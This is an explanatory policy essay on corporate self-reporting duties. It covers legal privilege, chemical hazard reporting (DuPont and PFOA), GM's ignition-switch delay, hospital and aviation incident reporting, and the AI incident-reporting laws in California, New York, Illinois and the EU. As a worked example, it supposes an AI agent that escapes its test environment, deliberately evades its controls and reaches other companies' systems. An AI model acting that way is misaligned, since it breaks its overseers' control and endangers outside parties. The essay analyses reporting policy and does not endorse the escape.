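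The trial judge ordered KBR to hand over records of its internal investigations. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the judge held that privilege covers a communication only if the company would not have made it except to get legal advice. KBR failed this test because federal contracting regulations and its own policies already called for these investigations.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the order. It held that privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an internal investigation, even if the investigation was also part of a compulsory compliance programme. Privilege also covers interviews by non-lawyers acting for the company's lawyers. The trial judge then ordered disclosure on different grounds, including that KBR had waived its privilege. The court rejected those grounds too in a second appeal, which Justia's *In re: Kellogg Brown & Root* (2015) summarises.

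The choice of test matters a great deal for self-disclosure duties because, under the appeal court's test, a legislature can order a company to investigate itself and still be unable to obtain the results. The trial judge's test would have made any investigation required by law available to the company's opponents.

#### Reporting without giving up privilege

The 2008 contractor rule requires larger contractors to give "full cooperation", but the definition of that term explicitly exempts them from waiving attorney-client privilege or handing over work product. They must give the government enough information to identify the offence, its extent and the people responsible. They must also answer requests for documents and let investigators speak to employees.

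Many commenters had feared that the rule would require companies to waive legal privilege. Officials replied in the Federal Register that companies must not use privilege as an excuse to withhold facts, because facts are never privileged. They added that the Defense Department's earlier voluntary programme had never required a waiver, and that contractors had routinely found ways to report wrongdoing without one.

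Companies usually write a new document for the authority. In the example of the escaped agent, the company could state in a letter when the agent escaped, which systems it reached, who was on duty and that an engineer had raised the network gap in March. It could attach the log and offer the engineer for interview. It would withhold the lawyer's notes and any advice on whether it had broken the law. Upjohn did something similar when it reported its payments and named the people it had questioned.

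A company has good reason to keep the two sets of documents apart, because US courts disagree about whether giving a privileged document to a regulator also makes it available to private plaintiffs. Congress has removed this risk for some reports. Under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a company doesn't waive privilege by reporting an attack to the federal government.

Privilege therefore does little to hinder a company that has decided to report. It matters more when a company wants to disclose little or hasn't decided whether it has anything to report.

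### What lawyers keep out of writing

The best evidence on how privilege affects record-keeping comes from investigations of cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. Forensic investigators are technical experts who work out how the attackers got in and what they took. Lawyers often hire them and direct their work in the hope of making it privileged.

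All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to record all the client's mistakes.

Many of the lawyers blamed recent court rulings, especially one against the bank Capital One in 2020. Thieves had stolen the personal data of about 100 million of its customers. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate at the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report described how the bank's defences had failed and what to fix. Mandiant sent it first to the law firm, which passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

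Customers sued, and the court ordered Capital One to give them the report because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank had a contract with Mandiant before the theft, and the report had gone to technical and management staff who could use it for ordinary business.

This reasoning resembles the test that the appeal court had rejected in the KBR case, but the Capital One court was in another part of the country and was applying the work-product doctrine. Companies in Washington, where the KBR ruling applies, did not have much more certainty. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* describes a January 2021 decision in which a federal court there ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over an expert analysis of a breach of its systems.

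The rulings gave opponents access to some reports but also led lawyers to ask for fewer. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of the firm's cases had produced written reports before the Capital One ruling, and that more than 75% now produced none. This is one person's estimate, but several others described the same change. If a legislature abolished privilege for AI incidents without doing anything else, lawyers might again ask for fewer reports.

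The missing reports are probably the ones a regulator would most want. Several lawyers said they were unlikely to request a report if the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit seemed likely, but were more willing if an attack had succeeded despite good defences. The existing reports therefore make security failures look less serious than they are. The EPA had a similar problem, since most of the disclosures it received were minor.

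Lawyers also influence the reports that investigators do write. One lawyer tells investigators to leave out adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Many lawyers want no written recommendations, because if an expert lists nine improvements and the client makes three, a plaintiff in the next case will ask about the other six.

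#### The effect on the investigation

These habits can make the investigation worse. Capital One's existing contract with Mandiant counted against its claim of privilege, so some lawyers now prefer an investigator who has never worked for the client and who therefore has to learn the network during an emergency. Some lawyers insist on being copied into every email, and investigators complained that evidence can disappear while they wait for permission to ask a question. The employees who know the systems best may have to leave a call after answering one question, because sharing information more widely weakens a claim of privilege.

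The client's lawyers also often decide how far the investigation goes. Investigators who depend on law firms for work said they were wary of suggesting extra tests. According to a disputed report, OpenAI's lawyers resisted a wider inquiry in 2026. A company without a written report has little to consult a year later, when half the people on the original calls may have left.

#### What regulators receive

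Regulators' access to information depended on how much power they had over the company. One law firm never gave regulators documents and answered their questions only by phone. One lawyer always complied with the securities regulator, because the client would have to deal with it again, but thought it wasn't worth cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency. A state insurance regulator could usually get what it wanted from insurers that had suffered a breach, because it could threaten to revoke their licences.

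One regulator said that it rarely obtained a report but could often establish a violation through phone calls with the company's lawyers and technical staff. This suggests that an authority can enforce a rule without the report, though it may learn less about how to prevent future attacks.

The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is across the industry. The researchers did not interview companies' own general counsels, and the people they did interview had interests at stake. Investigators would like to write reports that recommend more of their services, and lawyers who stress the danger of losing privilege keep control of a profitable business. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, so some of the caution about privilege protects clients from a small risk.

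Still, the lawyers were describing their own unflattering conduct, so their accounts are good evidence for the critics' prediction that companies will involve lawyers and write less down. But the main cause was fear of lawsuits rather than a duty to report. A confidential report to an agency might cause less of this behaviour than a public one, provided plaintiffs could not obtain it.

### The case for privilege

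The Supreme Court gave the standard defence of privilege in *Upjohn*. Lawyers can't give good advice without the facts, and employees may withhold them if an opponent could read their answers. Without that advice, companies would find it harder to obey complicated laws. The court added that privilege has to be predictable, because a company that can't tell whether a conversation will stay private will act as if it won't. The response to the Capital One ruling supports this.

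The privilege belongs to the company, which weakens the argument about employees. If the company cooperates with prosecutors, it can give them an engineer's interview without her consent. Lawyers commonly warn employees of this before an interview, and an engineer who understands the warning has less reason to be frank.

Privilege can also prevent early mistakes from becoming evidence. In one investigation, a chief executive immediately concluded that attackers had got in through the IT director's computer. Timestamps later showed that the attack began before anyone compromised that machine. An email stating that theory as fact could have misled a court.

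The strongest argument for privilege is that it makes companies more willing to investigate. In the earlier model, an investigation's files raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 35%, so a firm that found a problem was better off reporting it. Knowing about the problem then cost the firm 40, compared with 20 if it didn't know.

Now suppose privilege keeps those files secret, so the chance of discovery stays at 20%. Staying silent then costs the firm 30, which is less than reporting would cost. Knowing about a problem costs it 10 more than not knowing. If early repair would save the firm 15, it will investigate only if it has privilege, and it will then fix the problem without telling anyone.

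Whether that is a good outcome depends on who needs to know. If a developer finds and repairs a flaw in its own test environment, the public may be better off than if the developer had never looked. But if an agent has already entered other companies' systems, those companies need a warning, which a private repair doesn't give them.

Schwarcz and colleagues provide some evidence on whether companies investigate less without privilege. Courts rarely extend privilege to security checks that companies run before an attack. After a 2015 breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from the previous two years. The court ruled that the audits were normal business activities and that lawyers' supervision did not make them privileged.

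If companies needed privilege before they would look for problems, they should have cut back on checks. Most interviewees thought the danger of this was more theoretical than real, because the benefit of better security to a company far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff might one day read the audit. A few lawyers worried that some clients were holding back. More often, clients toned down the results. One client received an alarming assessment and told the investigators to leave it in draft.

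This evidence is encouraging for AI reporting duties, but it comes from tests that companies have a commercial reason to run, since they all want to keep intruders out. The threat of disclosure might do more to discourage tests with little commercial value, such as those that check whether a model can help with biological weapons.

#### Environmental audit laws

Many US states have tested the argument more directly. In 1993 Oregon passed the first law giving companies a privilege for their own environmental audits. Roughly half the states eventually adopted a privilege, immunity from penalties for violations that companies disclosed, or both. The privilege let a company keep an audit report out of court without involving a lawyer, but the company generally lost it if it failed to promptly correct the violations the audit found.

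The EPA opposed these laws because they could hide evidence of serious violations. Under its own Audit Policy, it promised only that it would not routinely request audit reports.

The evidence doesn't clearly show whether the privilege led to more audits. Several states introduced privilege and immunity together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and companies don't announce the audits they decide not to do. Toffel and Short's earlier study found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations when they had immunity from prosecution. That supports rewarding companies for reporting, but privilege works differently because a company can use it to avoid reporting.

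The study of hazardous-waste producers in Michigan, which offers both protections, doesn't settle the question either. It compared facilities within one state, so it can't show whether they would have audited less without the law.

The state laws make a useful distinction by typically excluding from privilege any information that environmental law already requires a company to collect, keep or report. A factory could withhold its auditor's opinion of a discharge but not the pollution readings that its permit required.

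### Duties that rest on conclusions and duties that rest on records

Privilege is most damaging to a duty that begins when a company reaches a conclusion. Under the contractor rule, for example, a company must report once it decides that its evidence is credible. Yukins (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, points out that the investigation preceding this decision may itself be privileged. He reports that some contractors disclose even petty matters, while others take a much narrower view of what they must disclose.

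Even an honest company often finds it difficult to decide whether it must disclose. Crawford, Orozco and Zhou (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of Disclosure Considerations for Government Contractors*, write that contractors frequently face "close calls". Some disclose and label the disclosure voluntary, because the facts may not quite require one. Others presumably don't disclose, and the government never learns of the matter.

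Suppose a law requires a developer to report within 15 days of concluding that a model deliberately got around its controls. After the escape in the earlier example, lawyers interview the engineers for six weeks and advise that the evidence of deliberate evasion is inconclusive. The developer reports nothing. If the authority later hears of the escape, it can obtain the log and question the engineers. But to prove that the developer broke the law, the authority must show what the developer had concluded and when, and the best evidence of that is in the lawyers' files.

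Now suppose the law requires the developer to keep network logs for a year, and to send the authority the relevant logs and a timeline within five days of any unauthorised connection from a test environment. The lawyers can still interview people in private, but the logs are not privileged, and the duty to send them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model was trying to do. If the logs are missing, the developer has broken the law whether or not the escape was serious.

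The payment-card industry already works roughly this way. Its rules require a company that loses card data to let a certified investigator examine the breach and share the findings with the industry's standards body. After the retailer Target lost customers' card data in 2013, it had two investigations, one for the card industry and one supervised by its lawyers. Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain material from the first, and a court allowed it to withhold material from the second.

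Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar division for cyberattacks in general. They would give companies a new privilege covering their response to an attack. It would not require a lawyer's involvement, and companies would not lose it by sharing documents with regulators or insurers. In return, companies would have to disclose standard forensic evidence. A more ambitious version would use automatic tools to preserve server logs and other files, so the company could not choose what to collect.

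Test results are harder to classify than logs. The Premera ruling suggests that a developer could not withhold routine safety tests by having a lawyer supervise them. But in a case involving the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected a consultant's communications because the lawyers had hired the consultant solely to help them judge whether the company was meeting card-security standards. A developer could try the same approach by having its lawyers commission a test of a dangerous capability to help them advise on whether it had to report. The consultant's analysis might then be privileged, though the underlying fact that the model had the capability would not be. A law that required developers to run the test, keep the results and submit them would make this approach much harder to use.

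Duties based on records also have weaknesses. The law has to name the records in advance, and a new kind of failure may not appear in any of them. Raw logs can be useless to an agency without the staff to interpret them. A developer can only hand over results from tests it has run, so the law would also have to specify which tests to run and how thoroughly.

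## Duties to report hazards before anyone is hurt

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model is in a similar position to a chemical company whose test animals develop tumours. Like the developer, the chemical company has usually done nothing wrong, nobody outside it knows about the result, and people may never be exposed to enough of the chemical to fall ill. But it could still lose customers if it reports the result. This makes it a better guide to how the developer will behave than contractors and cartel members, who report offences.

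Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems mainly for monitoring what AI does after release. To cover capabilities found before release, a reporting duty needs to start with a test result, as one in US chemical law has since 1977. Duties to report vehicle defects, harm to patients and aviation incidents are less similar to the duty needed for AI, but they provide evidence that is missing for the chemical duty.

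### Chemical companies and "substantial risk"

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA's guidance page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, explains that whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur, not on the chemical's economic benefits.

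This trigger is deliberately low. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) points out that evidence that reasonably supports a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion. If a study finds significantly more tumours in exposed animals, the company should consider reporting it at once, without first weighing it against other evidence. The same applies to a chemical still in research and development, even if the company believes nobody is exposed to it. An AI law with a similar trigger would cover a worrying test result from a model that only the developer's staff can use.

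A company risks a fine for each day it delays reporting. If it reports, it can keep its trade secrets confidential, but the rest of the report becomes public, and no rule stops regulators or plaintiffs from relying on it.

The duty requires companies to report hazard information they have or know about, but not to search for it, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, a filing that justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office. In its 2026 *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, EPA expects about 552 reports a year from only 35 companies. Nearly all come from large and medium-sized firms, mainly because those firms can afford toxicity tests, and a company that never tests its chemicals will rarely have anything to report.

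#### The amnesty of the 1990s

By 1990 the EPA had found in several enforcement cases that companies were explaining away serious results. The companies replied that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, which it denied, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from auditing their old studies. This second point was the critics' argument about disclosure duties, and the EPA responded by reducing the penalties for companies that came forward.

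In February 1991, EPA invited companies to search their files and hand over anything they should already have reported. It set the penalty at $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, with a limit of $1 million per company. Each company had to accept that every study it submitted counted as a violation, give up its right to a hearing and have a senior official certify the results. The agency warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out, and it kept the right to impose ordinary penalties on participants for reportable studies they left out.

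The $1 million limit gave companies with many unreported studies a reason to disclose them all, because a company reached the limit with its 167th animal study and paid nothing for later ones. Under the milder of two formulas that the EPA later applied to DuPont, failing to report one study for ten years would have cost about $3 million at the fines of the time. A company that considered only fines would have lost money by hiding a study unless the chance of discovery was below 0.2%.

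The EPA's filings give running totals of the reports it has received, so amnesty reports can be separated from ordinary ones. The calculation below uses the totals for June 2005, November 2013 (from the EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*), and December 2025.

| Source of reports | Initial submissions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | About 10,500 | Not applicable |
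| Ordinary reporting, January 1977 to June 2005 | About 5,560 | 195 |
| Ordinary reporting, July 2005 to November 2013 | 3,187 | 379 |
| Ordinary reporting, December 2013 to mid-December 2025 | 5,972 | 496 |
| Total | 25,222 | |

The 123 companies in the amnesty submitted almost twice as many reports as the whole industry had submitted through ordinary reporting in 28 years. Many firms had evidently kept reportable results in their files, despite a legal duty to report them that was backed by daily fines.

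The figures count submissions, and one submission can contain several studies. Some of the studies were probably unimportant, because a company that had reached the limit could add doubtful ones at no extra cost to protect itself from a later accusation. The amnesty combined lower penalties, clearer instructions and a threat of enforcement, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It rewarded companies for searching their files, not for running new tests. It therefore shows that they had withheld results, but not whether the duty had discouraged them from testing.

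A smaller case had a similar outcome. After the EPA took action against Hewlett-Packard in 1998, the company agreed to audit its other facilities, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. According to the EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the company submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which could otherwise have led to a million-dollar case.

#### DuPont and PFOA

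DuPont took part in the amnesty but still withheld one of its most important results. From 1951 it used the chemical PFOA in connection with Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it understood that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline allowed.

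The EPA learned of this in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont on behalf of local residents. Reporting the 1981 results under the amnesty would have cost DuPont at most $15,000 in penalties.

An EPA staff memorandum justifying the eventual settlement shows how a large penalty can shrink. The theoretical maximum for hiding the 1981 results was $183.8 million, or almost 20 years of daily fines. That would fall to about $6.1 million if a judge decided that DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted the agency's work, or to $16.6 million if the judge applied the full daily rate but only to the last five years before the complaint. DuPont was also ready to argue that the results merely confirmed animal studies and did not prove a substantial risk, although the EPA had told companies in 1991 that a result need not be conclusive.

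The amnesty weakened the charge about tap water. While running the amnesty, the EPA suspended part of its guidance on when to report contamination, and it did not publish a replacement until 2003. The judge had "great difficulty making sense of" the amnesty documents and whether they excused DuPont. The EPA agreed to seek penalties only for 1992 to 1996, which reduced the starting figure for that charge to about $1 million.

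In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million for eight violations and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA described the fine as the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

During the negotiations, DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of documents, which contained three more studies that the company should have reported. From July 2006 it submitted another 176 studies of rats that had inhaled chemicals. The EPA found that 57 of these met the reporting criteria, according to the enforcement record *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*.

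DuPont didn't report the 1981 results, although doing so would have cost little. It may have sincerely believed they weren't reportable, but it also had more to fear from its neighbours than from the EPA. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 lawsuits over PFOA. An amnesty that covers only the regulator's fines leaves a company exposed to such lawsuits.

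#### Unclear rules and unread reports

A low reporting threshold leads to early reports only if companies agree on what it covers. Nearly 50 years after TSCA Section 8(e) was enacted, companies still complain that they can't tell what it requires them to report. In EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, the manufacturer 3M calls many parts of the guidance ambiguous. The agency agreed that the guidance needed updating and planned a draft for 2026.

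Officials also need to read the reports. EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 substantial-risk reports, which had been growing for four years. At recent rates, that is more than five years' worth of reports. Staff marked 920 of them as high interest and sent those to colleagues elsewhere in the agency. The public could read the non-confidential reports online in the meantime, but a company that had reported promptly might have waited years for the right official to notice its report.

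### Carmakers and other manufacturers

US carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. Like the contractor rule, this duty depends on the company's own conclusion. But in 1983 a federal court ruled, in a case against General Motors, that the duty also applies to a carmaker that should have determined there was a defect.

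GM's faulty ignition switch shows how much time can still pass before a company reports a hazard. In some small cars, a heavy key ring or a bump could turn the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled and the airbags lost power, so they might not deploy in a crash. GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2005 but treated it as an inconvenience to customers, because drivers could still steer and brake. They rejected a redesign as too expensive. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which later confused colleagues trying to work out why airbags had failed only in older cars.

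Outsiders made the connection sooner. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash linked the switch to the airbags. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died took apart old and new switches and found the change. GM began a recall in February 2014 that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

For years, GM's staff failed to recognise a safety defect, partly because the engineers who studied stalling and those who studied airbags did not combine what they knew. The delay after that is harder to excuse. By the spring of 2012, as GM admitted in a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, some of its staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags. GM did not tell the regulator for nearly two more years.

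The law firm that investigated the affair for GM also found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. In a 2008 training presentation, GM told staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". These habits fit the critics' prediction that firms will write less down, although GM also had reason to fear lawsuits.

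The penalty for late reporting was small compared with the cost of a recall. In May 2014 GM paid $35 million, the most the regulator could then impose for a related series of violations. Congress tripled the limit the following year. GM also paid $900 million to settle with prosecutors, but by then the recall was over a year old.

A duty to hand over records did not solve the problem either. Since 2003, carmakers have had to send the regulator regular data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, whether or not they suspect a defect. The regulator therefore had some of the relevant information, including the trooper's report, but twice decided not to open an investigation. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised it for failing to check and analyse such data properly.

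The reporting trigger for other consumer products is closer to the one for chemicals. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a potentially hazardous defect. The company can normally investigate for up to ten working days first. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is $17.15 million. The law restricts what the agency can publish from a report, and a company that reports and quickly starts a recall can avoid a preliminary official finding that its product is defective.

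Even with a low trigger and a 24-hour deadline, some companies report very late. The consumer group Public Citizen calculated in 2008 that companies fined for late reporting took an average of almost three years to report, and that the agency then took about seven months to warn the public. The average covers only companies that the agency caught and fined, so it doesn't measure how long a typical company waits.

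### Hospitals that do not recognise harm

None of these records includes hazards that nobody reported. Researchers can estimate them for hospitals, because patients' medical records exist whether or not anyone files an incident report. Reviewers can search the medical records for harm and then check whether the hospital noticed it.

Two studies by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) separate recognising an event from reporting it to an authority, steps that other evidence usually combines. However, most of the events had already harmed someone, so they resemble a dangerous AI capability less closely than a chemical test does.

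HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimates that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Staff didn't consider another 61% of these events reportable. They commonly reported events like the remaining 25%, but hadn't reported them this time.

For the later study, reviewers examined the records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and identified 299 harmful events. The hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49% of those events and definitely captured 94, or 35%.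 The inspector general could not tell in the other 16% of cases, so the true share captured was between 35% and 51%.

That looks like a large improvement on 14%, but part of it may come from a change in method. The later study gave hospitals credit for events they found through any surveillance system, while the earlier one looked at incident reports.

#### From the hospital to the authorities

About half the states require hospitals to report certain serious events, and Medicare requires them to report some infections. Hospitals that fail to report the infections can lose 1% of their Medicare payments. But Medicare cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores, so reporting infections honestly can also cost a hospital money.

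HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but hospitals had reported only five of those 15. They had reported four of the nine that Medicare required and one of the eight that states required (two events fell under both sets of rules). Because the sample is so small, the national share of required events that hospitals reported could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth to three-fifths.

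An earlier check of 293 events found that state rules covered 35, but hospitals had reported only three to the states. This rate isn't directly comparable with the later five out of 15, because the 35 included events that the hospitals had never noticed. The later rate would probably have been lower if it had included such events too.

#### Failure to recognise or decision to conceal?

In the 2025 study, hospitals said that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and that recording another 18% was not hospital practice. One hospital didn't report an intestinal infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it. The reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission, so Medicare required a report.

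The hospitals provided these explanations, and staff who had hidden an event would be unlikely to tell a federal inspector. In the earlier study, any deliberate concealment was probably concentrated in the 25% of events that staff would normally have reported but did not, but the cases where staff were busy or forgot were probably concentrated there too.

Severity might help to separate the two explanations. Staff should have reported a larger share of severe events than of events that caused temporary harm if they overlooked only minor problems, and a smaller share if they were hiding embarrassing mistakes. They reported severe events about as often as temporary harm, which could mean that both things happened or that neither was common.

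The failures to report captured events are more worrying, because someone in the hospital already knew about the events. HHS OIG found that two of the events hospitals had not reported to states contributed to patients' deaths. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery. When the inspector general asked, the hospital could not confirm whether it had sent a report. The study counted such answers as failures to report, so it may slightly overstate how often hospitals failed to report.

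A heavier penalty could deter concealment, but it can't make a nurse report something the nurse regards as a normal complication. Hospitals need clearer definitions and independent checks of their records to catch those cases. The inspector general recommended a shared classification of patient harm for this reason.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation has had more success in getting people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

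The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 with a reporting programme that offered limited immunity. It soon concluded that people would report more freely if someone other than the regulator received the reports. NASA took over collecting them in 1976 and has since received more than two million reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

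Suppose a pilot climbs past an assigned altitude by mistake. The pilot reports it to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for the name and contact details. A NASA analyst reads the report and may phone with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no record of the name.

If the FAA discovers the mistake from radar, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will impose no fine or suspension if the mistake wasn't deliberate, the pilot hadn't broken another rule in the previous five years, and the pilot can produce the stamped strip to show that the report went in within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

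Controllers and radar can detect many of the mistakes that pilots make, so a report works as cheap insurance.

#### Denmark's change of law in 2001

Denmark provides some evidence of what happens when a duty to report comes with protection, which the American scheme can't do because it is voluntary. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law made reporting compulsory, protected reporters from prosecution and discipline, and kept their reports confidential. It also set penalties for controllers who failed to report and officials who broke confidentiality. Gross negligence, sabotage and drug or alcohol abuse remained punishable.

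Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Reports of serious events, in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, only roughly tripled, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other new reports concerned things that controllers had not previously bothered, or dared, to mention.

This is strong evidence that controllers had been withholding reports, because the number of mistakes is very unlikely to have risen 65-fold in a year. But the law introduced immunity, confidentiality and a duty to report at the same time, and Naviair also encouraged its staff to report and told them what it did with the results. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the duty increased reporting beyond what immunity and confidentiality would have achieved without it.

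#### More reports and more safety

Serious accidents in Danish airspace were too rare before 2001 for anyone to measure a fall afterwards, so the figures don't show that flying became safer. A near-miss report prevents an accident only if somebody recognises the pattern and changes something.

In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, then examined existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other near the airport. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had access to this information before the crash but had not moved the helicopter route.

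Hospitals also make little use of the events they capture. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, and made improvements after 11.

### What explains the differences?

The table compares the four fields, with separate rows for the two aviation schemes.

| Duty or scheme | Trigger | Penalty for silence | Protection for the reporter | Measured result |
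|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical hazards, section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | Daily fines | Trade secrets; limited fines during the amnesty | About 195 ordinary reports a year until 2005; about 10,500 overdue ones under the amnesty |
| Vehicle defects | The carmaker determines, or should have determined, that there is a safety defect | $35 million at most in 2014; tripled in 2015 | No general use limit | GM reported nearly two years after some staff knew |
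| Hospital harm | Events and infections on official lists | Lower Medicare payments; state rules vary | Varies by recipient | Hospitals reported 5 of 15 captured events that the rules covered |
| US aviation | The reporter's own judgement | None, because reporting is voluntary | Names removed; usually no fine or suspension for unintended violations | More than two million reports; unreported events unknown |
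| Danish air traffic control | Listed safety events | Punishment for not reporting | Immunity and confidentiality | About 15 reports before the law, 980 in the first year |

The chemical amnesty and the Danish law provide the best evidence about protecting those who report, since each allows a comparison of the same industry under different terms. In both cases, many who had stayed silent came forward once reporting became less risky. The amnesty is more relevant to AI developers, because the reporters were companies with test results in their files. But it recovered old information only once, under a threat of enforcement, and a company that expects another amnesty has a reason to delay reporting until then.

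The clarity of the trigger probably matters too. A controller can see on a radar screen whether two aircraft came closer than permitted. A hospital has to decide whether an infection came from its care or from the patient's illness, and GM's engineers had to decide whether stalling was dangerous. But precision alone isn't enough, since the infection that one hospital wrongly attributed to the patient fell under a fairly precise rule.

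Comparisons between industries are much weaker. In aviation, most reports come from individuals who fear losing a licence or a job, and a regulator can easily remove that fear. A company that reports a defect may have to recall millions of cars, and one that reports a toxic chemical may face thousands of lawsuits. Immunity from fines doesn't remove those costs, so DuPont might have stayed silent even with the protection pilots get.

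Outsiders are also less likely to discover a hazard before it hurts anyone. Injuries produce medical records and crashes leave wreckage, but there was no trace of DuPont's blood tests outside the company until a lawsuit forced it to hand over the files.

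## What AI laws require developers to report

US chemical law required DuPont to report a worrying test result whether or not anyone had fallen ill. The AI laws in force or enacted by December 2026 require less. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers to report some incidents, but none clearly requires them to report a dangerous capability when they find one.

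### Four laws compared

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The details below come from the signed version, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text is the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in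 AI Regulation* (2026).

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can comply. Meta refused to sign it, but a provider that doesn't sign must still obey the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
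|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers (models above 10^26 operations) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same | The same | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
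| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
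| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | The same | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; the Code adds the chain of events and, later, the root cause |
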